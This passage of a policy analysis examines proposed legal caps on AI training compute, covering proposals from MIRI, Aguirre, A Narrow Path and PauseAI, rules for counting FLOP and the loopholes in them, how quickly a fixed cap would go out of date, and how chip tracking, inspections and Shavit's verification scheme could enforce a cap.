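Some researchers and campaigners have drafted caps that go further than anything in Congress. Their proposals have no legal force, but a government that wanted a cap quickly might copy them.

The strictest proposal is a draft international agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a research group that has warned for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone. Under its draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the figure in the Sanders and Casar bill and about three times the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit. The Llama run used 38 times the limit.

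MIRI's draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is the later training that makes a model's general abilities more useful, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Without this separate limit, a company could keep improving a powerful existing model, such as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Sanders and Casar address the same problem by forbidding all fine-tuning of advanced systems during their pause.

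Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher limit in *Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay. He would forbid training above 10^27 FLOP and running a model at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. The speed limit, meant to keep powerful models from thinking much faster than people can follow, isn't relevant to a cap on training. The training limit is twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year after Grok 4, they would have reached 10^27 FLOP around January 2026, so the limit could already be restrictive, though it was generous when Aguirre proposed it.

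*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in October 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It proposes national licensing and an international treaty that sets several compute levels. Private developers would need permission at the lower levels, and only a single international laboratory could exceed the highest. The rule should still count as a cap despite this exemption, since every company would face a legal maximum.

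PauseAI, a campaign group, wants governments to ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed. It has defined these as any that have more than 10^12 parameters, are trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or are expected by their developers to be more capable than GPT-4. An international agency would decide which training runs could go ahead. This is formally a licensing rule, but it would probably count as a cap under the lenient reading because nobody can currently guarantee the safety of such systems.

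The limits differ by a factor of 1,000 partly because MIRI and Aguirre have different goals. MIRI wants to stop AI from becoming more capable at all, and it leaves a wide margin because better methods will let developers do more with the same compute. Aguirre wants to keep powerful AI tools and rule out systems that could replace or overpower people. Either limit would count as a cap for this question if a developed country enacted it.

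If the United States and China merely signed MIRI's agreement in December, the question should resolve No, as in the invented South Korean case.

The table compares the proposals. The last column assumes that a developed country has put the proposal into law.

| Proposal | Number | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it | Would it be a cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At least 10^25 operations, adjusted yearly | Training, modifying and first release of advanced systems | Department of Artificial Intelligence and federal prosecutors | Yes during the pause, then probably a licensing rule |
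| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | More than 20 megawatts, or any size if used for AI at scale | Building and upgrading data centres | Energy Department, with the Commerce Department for exports | No |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | More than 10^26 operations | Release by developers who refuse to take part in testing | Energy Department | No |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616, lapsed) | More than 10^26 operations, and 10^20 per second for data centres | Release of models that the safety office finds too risky | New office in the Commerce Department | No |
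| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP, and 10^23 for post-training | Training | Member governments and an international body | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP, and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model | Training and running models | National governments, backed by an international agreement | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path* | Several levels of compute | Training without a licence, and all private training above the highest level | National regulators and an international commission | Yes |
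| PauseAI's proposal | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or abilities beyond GPT-4 | Training of general systems without a guarantee of safety | International agency | On the lenient reading only |

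## How would the limit be defined and measured?

A cap of 10^25 FLOP needs rules for which operations count toward it. The total for a single model can vary by a factor of five or more depending on those rules, so they can determine whether a project is legal. Drafters also have to decide whether the cap should change over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute.

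### Which operations count?

In the invented example below, a developer builds one model under a 10^25 cap. Each row adds another part of the work to the total.

| Part of the work | Compute | Total so far | Legal if the law counts this far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Post-training | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data | 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |
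| An earlier pre-training run that failed | 4 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Training a "teacher" model before the cap began | 2 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | No |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which discusses thresholds for reports and tests, recommends counting only the first row, for three reasons. First, scaling laws describe pre-training, so there is little evidence on what a combined total would mean. Second, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and the largest addition Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Third, customers fine-tune the same model many times, so somebody would have to recalculate the total for every version.

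The second reason is weaker than it used to be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still puts fine-tuning at less than 1% of pre-training compute, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, can now take far more. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pre-training. If a cap ignored post-training, a developer could pre-train with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then use 10^26 FLOP for reinforcement learning. A cap therefore has to include post-training or, as in MIRI's draft agreement, limit it separately.

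Synthetic data is text that one AI model writes for another to learn from. The EU AI Act's preamble, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, counts the compute used to generate it toward the training total, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. Writing text takes only the prediction step, so it uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. A 400-billion-parameter model that writes 1 trillion tokens uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of a 10^25 FLOP limit. But a developer who keeps only the best tenth of the text needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 80% of the limit, to get 1 trillion usable tokens. The law should probably count the discarded text too, since picking the best of ten answers is how the developer gets better data.

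Failed runs are easier to deal with. The EU's estimate covers computing that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, so a discarded run would presumably not count. Counting it would punish developers for faulty hardware. But a developer could stop a run at 9 × 10^24, call it a failure and start a "new" run from the saved parameters. The law could prevent this by counting any run whose parameters or data end up in the finished model.

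The hardest compute to account for is the teacher's in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Producing a student requires compute for training the teacher, generating the teacher's outputs and training the student, but most policies count only the student's training.

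A cap would have to specify whether the compute used to train a "teacher" model counts toward the total for a "student" model trained on its answers. If it didn't count, a developer could stay within the limit while training a student on the answers of a foreign model that used 10^27 FLOP. Counting all of it could make a student small enough to run on a phone illegal, and the developer might not know the teacher's total. A drafter who wanted a workable law would probably exclude the teacher's training compute and accept the loophole.

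### Are all operations equal?

A computer can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) objects that Biden's executive order applied the same threshold to integer and floating-point operations, although a less precise operation usually improves the model less. The EU's threshold counts only floating-point operations, so she thinks a developer might avoid it by training with integer operations.

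A drafter could weight each operation by its number of bits, as American export rules do when measuring chip performance. A cap of 10^25 operations at 16 bits would then allow 4 × 10^25 operations at 4 bits. This would encourage developers to train at low precision, and the cap would become looser as they got better at it. Counting all operations equally would encourage higher precision, because a developer with a fixed number of operations will want each to be as useful as possible. Counting them equally seems better for a cap, mainly because it is harder to game.

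The law must also say how to arrive at the count. The European Commission's guidelines describe one method based on hardware and another based on the model's architecture. The two can disagree:

- **Top speed or actual speed.** Suppose 10,000 H100s train a model for 28 days. At a realistic 40% of their top speed they perform about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just inside a 10^25 cap. At top speed they would have performed 2.4 × 10^25, so a law that used the manufacturer's figure would make the run illegal.
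- **Repeated work.** To save memory, some developers recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them. This can add about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which turns the 6 in the formula into an 8. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula then takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations on the chips.

Heim and Koessler don't think such details are critical, because the compute used for the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. This is reasonable for a reporting threshold, where an error of a third means a developer files its first report a few months early or late. But under a cap, developers would aim just below the limit, and the same error could determine whether an engineer had committed a crime. A government would also have to write an accounting standard for compute before imposing a cap. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, no such standard exists, and practice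 can differ even between divisions of one company.

### Modified and combined models

Other people can keep training a model after its developer publishes it. Under the EU's rule, they take on a developer's duties only if their modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If nobody knows the original total, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

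This would be a bad rule for a cap. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and ten other companies improve it in turn, each adding 30% to the running total. No company adds as much as a third, but the last version has been trained with about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, twelve times the limit.

If every modified model inherited the full total, the first company would reach the limit a little over a third of the way through its own training, and the chain would end there. But a school that adapted a model already at 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP might then break the law by accident. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, instead set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. Pistillo and colleagues explain that a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than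 $10 million. A cap could combine the two approaches by making modified models inherit the total but exempting very small changes, perhaps those below a thousandth of the limit.

No quantitative threshold will catch every important modification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset quickly changed a model's capabilities, using far less than a third of the original compute.

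A developer can also combine several models that are each within the limit. Hooker's examples are ensembles, which average the answers of separately trained models, and products that pass a question through a series of models. If the limit applies to each model separately, a developer could train five models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, using 4.5 × 10^25 in total. The combination could outperform any one of the five but would probably be weaker than a single model trained with the whole amount, so splitting the work only partly avoids the cap.

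A limit on each company's total training compute per year would remove the advantage of splitting. It would need rules on subsidiaries and joint ventures, and it would restrict a company that trained a hundred harmless small models as much as a company that trained one large model. It should still count as a cap for the Manifold question, because a company could not lawfully exceed a stated amount. A limit per cluster, like the data centre rules, would limit only the speed of training unless the law also limited how long a run could last.

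### Is compute the right thing to measure?

Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research arm when she wrote her essay, has a more basic objection. She thinks training compute predicts risk too poorly for any fixed limit to work, however carefully a government defines it.

Part of her evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Over two years, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters on one public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77%. She also points out that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. That ratio overstates the difference in training compute, because the smaller model trained on about 15 trillion tokens and the larger on 3.5 trillion. By the 6 × N × D estimate, Llama 3 8B took around 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 3.8 × 10^24. The newer model therefore did better with about a fifth of the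 compute, still a large gain for models released less than a year apart.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can say where danger begins. Scaling laws predict a model's error much better than they predict whether it can do a particular task, such as planning a cyberattack. She finds no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. The American order, for example, sets a lower figure of 10^23 for biological models. One protein model had already exceeded that sixfold, apparently without being any more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid the lower figure by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

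Her third argument has become more important since 2024. Developers can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer before it answers, by having it pick the best of many attempts, or by giving it a search engine. None of this adds to training compute. Hooker cites a 2023 estimate, as do Heim and Koessler, that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained at a cap of 10^25 FLOP might then perform like an unimproved one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

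In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws built around pre-training would miss progress that came from reasoning. He relied partly on reports, which he acknowledged were disputed, that the latest big pre-training runs had disappointed their developers. His warning doesn't depend on those reports, because reasoning can weaken a cap even if larger pre-training runs still help. A law can count the compute used in the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but no training cap covers the compute the model later uses to reason for each user.

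#### The replies, and whether they support a cap

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because it predicts a model's error, which predicts its abilities, which predict the harm it might do, and each prediction is inexact. But they think Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds. In their view, a threshold picks out a few models for closer study, and officials then use test results to decide what to do. Pistillo and colleagues, several of them at the Institute for Law & AI, agree and want a way to update the threshold. Heim is an author of both papers, so they are not independent.

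Compute can be measured before training, and it is also hard to fake. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test, but using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* says that, at least until GPT-4, the leading language models were consistently those trained with the most compute. Even the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, from a body set up by large AI companies, calls compute a useful stand-in until better measures are ready.

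These replies are convincing for reporting thresholds, but they mostly count against a permanent cap. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger light, provisional duties, and that stricter duties need a more precise measure or a higher threshold. A cap is about the most burdensome duty possible, and it leaves no second stage at which a test could clear a harmless model. Heim and Koessler do allow precautions based on compute alone if the government can lift them when they prove unnecessary. A licensing rule fits that condition well, but a temporary pause fits it less well because a developer can't end the pause early by showing that its own model is safe.

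Supporters of a cap also argue that if a model might be dangerous as soon as it exists, a government can't wait to test it and has to rely on a cruder measure. The replies don't address this argument. On this view, blocking some harmless models is acceptable if it prevents a catastrophic one. Whether that's right depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how valuable the blocked models would have been, and better rules for counting compute can't settle either question. Hooker's point about small models weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because a cap still limits how capable a model can be with the methods available at the time, even if it can't guarantee that every model below it is safe.

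### How quickly would a fixed cap go out of date?

Those methods keep improving. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a developer needs only 1/g as much compute to build an equally capable model a year later. To hold capability constant, the government would have to lower the cap at the same rate:

cap after t years = starting cap ÷ g^t

If training becomes 3x more efficient each year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP must fall to 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24, after two years to keep restricting the same capabilities. If it becomes 6x more efficient each year, the cap must fall to 10^25 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^23, which is roughly the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

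| Growth in efficiency | Cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x a year | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| 3x a year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 6x a year | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

Nobody has a good estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error had halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8x reduction a year, but their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 1.8x and 5.3x. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4x. Later that year Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores instead and got higher estimates than they had in 2024. None of these figures is from 2026, so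 the current rate could be higher or lower than all of them.

There is some evidence that a low cap would erode more slowly. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from methods that help large models more than small ones. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would gain less from these methods. A cap might also slow research by ruling out large experiments, though it would give every developer a strong reason to work on efficiency.

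If the government left the cap at 10^25, it would delay a given capability by a few years but wouldn't prevent it, because developers would keep learning to do more with the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about fifty times that much compute. If efficiency grew 3x a year, a developer could match Grok 4 within the cap about three and a half years after its release, in early 2029. At 6x a year, it would take a little over two years, until the autumn of 2027.

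Lowering the cap would also extend its restrictions from a few rich companies to university departments and hobbyists. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting enough chips for 10^25 operations at about $7 million in 2024. At that price, 4.1 × 10^22 operations, the five-year figure for 3x growth, would cost about $29,000, and chips keep getting cheaper.

There are also reasons to raise a limit. Heim and Koessler mention that officials may learn that models of a given size are less dangerous than they feared, and that society may get better at defending itself. The limit in the Sanders and Casar bill could go up or down each year, depending on who was in charge of adjusting it.

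### How many models would a fixed number catch?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds by the end of 2028. They used past data on AI models and their training compute to project developers' total training compute for each year, then divided that total among large and small models in roughly the same proportions as in the past.

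| Threshold | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

They also expect each year to add more models than the year before. Similar growth has already occurred at lower thresholds. According to Pistillo and colleagues, only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 did by 2024. The forecast could easily be wrong if developers put their compute into fewer, larger models, or if reinforcement learning changes how they divide it.

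Under a threshold, 165 models would mean 165 sets of reports for officials to read. A cap would make developers shrink or abandon all 165 if it applied worldwide and had started before any of them existed, while a national cap would affect only the runs it covered. The forecast assumes that no cap exists, so it doesn't show how many models would be trained under one.

A limit set relative to the largest training run would cover a fairly steady number of models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that each year from 2025 to 2028, only 14 to 16 models will use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Hooker also prefers a relative rule, with extra scrutiny for the top 5 or 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on several measures of risk and not on compute alone. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also asks policymakers to consider limits that adjust over time.

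These designs work for thresholds because the largest run can keep growing, but they would have odd effects as caps. Suppose a worldwide law forbade anyone to exceed a tenth of the largest run so far, and that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The limit would stay fixed at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, because no later run could lawfully become the largest. If only one country had the law, a developer abroad could raise that country's limit by training a larger model. A ban on the top 10 percent of runs would be worse, because a developer can't know before it trains what everyone else will train that year, and some runs would always be in the top 10 percent.

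A law could lower the cap on a fixed schedule, for example by setting it at 10^25 FLOP in the first year and cutting it to a third of the previous year's figure each year after that. Developers could plan for it, but the schedule would be wrong if efficiency grew faster or slower than expected. A fixed, falling or relative cap should count equally for the Manifold question, as long as developers can work out the legal maximum before starting a run.

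## How would a cap be enforced?

A government could enforce a cap of 10^25 FLOP against its best-known AI companies with fairly ordinary methods, such as sales records, site visits and tips from employees. It would have much more trouble finding a company that trained in secret on a thousand chips, or proving from the chips alone what they had computed. Both problems get harder as the cap gets lower, because a company needs fewer chips to exceed it.

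### How many chips would a forbidden run need?

At a realistic 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, an H100 does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes:

10^25 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

A company with 10,000 H100s needs 29 days, and one with 1,000 needs 290 days. The last column of the table is based on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) and assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site.

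| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Can outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | Very unlikely, since it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | Difficult, since it looks like many other buildings |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | Mostly yes, by satellite |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Yes |

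Cooling equipment is the main visible sign of a large AI data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which look odd on a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket. The evidence for a detection cut-off between these sizes is thin and comes mainly from one test, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

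A company could use fewer chips by training for longer. If training runs of more than about 15 months rarely make sense, as Epoch AI estimated, the smallest practical cluster is about 6,300 H100s for 10^26 FLOP, 630 for 10^25 and 63 for 10^24. Satellites could help a government enforce a cap of 10^26, because even a slow violation would need a site almost large enough for them to detect. With a cap of 10^25, they would detect only companies that used far more chips to finish sooner. They would be almost useless for MIRI's limit of 10^24, which regulators would have to enforce through chip records and informers.

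### One forbidden run, from purchase to finished model

Suppose a country bans training with 10^25 FLOP or more, as the Sanders and Casar pause would, and a company decides to break the ban with a run of exactly 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s.

The company first has to get 10,000 chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, according to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), so 10,000 would cost about $310 million. Few firms sell AI chips in such quantities, and the government could order them to hand over their sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder could be traced too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a hundred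 times as many as the company needs.

Sales records also become less reliable when a buyer resells its chips or rents them out. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

The government could also require owners to register large clusters, but to enforce a 10^25 cap, the registry would have to include clusters of several hundred chips. The 2023 US executive order would have missed this company, because its reporting threshold for clusters was equal to about 100,000 H100s at top speed.

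If the company rents its chips instead, the cloud firm can check the customer's identity, as banks do. It also knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, so it could warn the regulator about a large job without looking at the customer's data. But it would also report many innocent customers, because a company that rents the same chips to run a finished chatbot would have the same rental record. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include identity checks by cloud firms.

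The law could also require developers to notify the regulator before any training run above, say, 10^24 FLOP. A company that plans to break the cap won't send an honest notice, but prosecutors could then charge it with failing to give notice, which is easier to prove than the exact number of operations in a run.

During training, the site draws at least 10 megawatts day and night. Most offices and shops use much less power at night, so the electricity company can pick out the few customers that don't. Some will be aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Researchers estimated that there were probably only between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide in 2023, though they thought this estimate was low. A national regulator could visit every one in its territory.

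An inspector who enters a data centre can recognise it immediately and count the chips, but will find it harder to tell whether they are training a model or running one, because the same chips can do both. The network is a clue, since training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025. To measure the size of a training run, the inspector needs the company's logs. These should record the number of parameters and tokens, from which an auditor can estimate the compute used and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. If the logged work accounts for only half of the chips' working hours, the company has to explain the rest.

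An employee might report a run above the cap before any inspector arrives. The paper describing DeepSeek-V3 has 199 authors, even though the model took only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the cap. Technicians, builders and chip suppliers would also know about the site. A government could protect informers from dismissal and pay them a reward. This would cost far less than the other methods.

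Once the 29-day training run ends, the regulator can still fine the company or prosecute its managers, but it can't be sure of finding every copy of the model, because anyone with access can copy the weights without leaving a trace. A registry that owners update every 90 days, or a yearly inspection, could miss the whole run. The early checks are therefore the most useful, even though they provide weaker evidence of a crime.

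### Shavit's scheme for checking what chips have computed

Ordinary audits depend on logs that the company writes itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check those logs against records made by the chips. The method uses a hash, a short code computed from a larger file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

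The scheme works like this:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory.
2. At random moments, software built into the chip briefly pauses its work and copies the part of the model in its memory. The company stores the copy. The chip saves a hash of it where the company can't alter it, or sends the hash to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The company keeps a "training transcript" for each run. This contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model saved along the way.
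4. Inspectors choose some of the company's chips at random. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the company has to produce the matching copy and the transcript of the run it came from.
6. The inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training. If they start from one checkpoint and arrive at roughly the next one, the transcript is probably genuine, and they can use it to work out the compute.

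The company wouldn't have to show inspectors its data or its model. It would first give them only hashes of the transcript, and the last step would take place on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

#### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Suppose the company in the example owns 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for its forbidden run. A copy shows only the training done so far, so even one made on the last day would show a run just below the cap. Shavit suggests that inspectors who want to catch a run before it reaches the cap should use a lower threshold. If they investigate anything above 5 × 10^24 FLOP, copies from the second half of the run, or about 14.5 days, would count as evidence.

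In Shavit's example, each chip makes a copy once every ten days on average. The chance that a chip makes at least one in 14.5 days is 1 − e^(−1.45), or about 77%. Only one in ten of the company's chips took part in the run, so a chip chosen at random has a 7.7% chance of exposing it. The chance that n chips all fail to expose the run is about 0.923^n, which falls below 10% when n reaches 29. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching the company by checking 29 of its 100,000 chips.

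Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help the company, because inspectors would have more time to pick one of them. Hiding the run among many companies' chips would help more, since each company would contribute only a small share of its chips. To counter this, inspectors would have to sample the world's chips as if one company owned them all. Shavit calculated that catching a 10^25 run this way would take about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

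He assumed a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. There are already about 20 million, though many are slower. A lower cap also requires more checks, so on his assumptions a cap of 10^24 would need more than 2,000 inspectors. That's a large agency, though many countries employ more tax inspectors.

#### What the scheme assumes

The scheme needs a complete chip directory, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. It also needs chips that run only approved built-in software and show damage if someone tampers with them. Many of the chips sold before 2023 lacked the necessary features, which may be impossible to add. The scheme also excludes gaming chips, on the assumption that they are too inefficient for the largest runs.

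Two technical problems were unsolved when Shavit wrote. One was how to tell automatically whether a chip is training an AI model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Until someone finds a way, some chips would have to be exempt from making copies, and a company might train a model on those chips.

The other was fake transcripts. Step 6 builds on an earlier method called "proof of learning", which lets a developer show that it trained a particular model. Other researchers had already found ways to fool that method, and a company hiding a crime would have more reason to try. It would also know the true transcript and might be willing to spend more on the fake than on the original run. Shavit hoped that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheat could never be sure its fake would pass. This might deter a company with a lot to lose, but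 it wouldn't prove that a transcript was real.

#### What has happened since 2023

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) discusses other ways to check compliance: chips that certify their own work, devices that record network traffic, sensors that estimate computing from outside the chip, and partial repeats of training. Using several independent checks would make violations harder to hide than using only one.

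Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip-based controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible within months. In November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate and still thought two to five years was the best guess. Unless there has been a big advance since then, a cap passed this December would have to rely on people visiting sites and reading records. The United States already does this in other industries. For example, it has two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

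### Checking where chips are

The technology closest to everyday use can show where a chip is but not what it computes. American politicians want to use it to stop chips from being smuggled to China.

Nvidia's version is a program called Fleet Intelligence. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), it collects a chip's power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with a digital certificate built into the chip and sends them to Nvidia. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A longer delay doesn't necessarily mean the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. In December 2025 an Nvidia official expected the accuracy to match that of other internet-based services,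 according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. That is accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not to identify a particular building.

The program was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States to use it. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the tool will verify chips' identity and location for export control audits by BIS. Nvidia will also continue to visit some customers after delivery.

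The announcement left unclear when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it would cover and what would happen to a company that refused, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far, about half a percent of the world's AI chips. The requirement is also a company policy, so Nvidia could change it.

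The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, would make location checks a legal duty. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several methods, including signals from the chip and regular inspections. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

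The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes Foster's account more believable.

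Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that the bill describes the inspections as "periodic" and doesn't require them to be random or unannounced, so a smuggler who knew the date could move the evidence first. The one-year deadline also means a bill signed this December might not lead to any checks until December 2027.

The bill's chances improved in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the measure in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The defence bill still had to pass.

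Neither measure would do much to enforce an American cap. Both apply to chips abroad, while most of the largest known training runs have taken place in the United States. A chip in Texas that reports its location correctly could still be used in a forbidden run. Location checks would help with step 1 of Shavit's scheme, though, because inspectors could check whether a chip was where the directory listed it.

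### Inspections under MIRI's draft agreement

The United States and China wouldn't trust each other to police their own companies, so MIRI's draft requires much closer checks than a national cap would. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Each country would also give the coalition a register of the chips in these clusters and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval. Factories that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

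Inspectors at the declared sites could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the work the owner had declared. The owner would have to switch off any chips if inspectors couldn't tell whether their use complied with the rules. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to see the code and data and then give written approval.

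The limit is as low as 16 chips because Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach the 10^24 cap in two years. Their calculation assumes fast 8-bit arithmetic. At the speed used in the table above, the same chips would take about five years. They admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and they allow two years for registering the smallest clusters.

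The draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites at short notice. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the whole Executive Council must agree to each one, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have satellites, spies and informers (the draft offers informers asylum). Even so, the veto is a serious weakness in an agreement designed for two countries that distrust each other.

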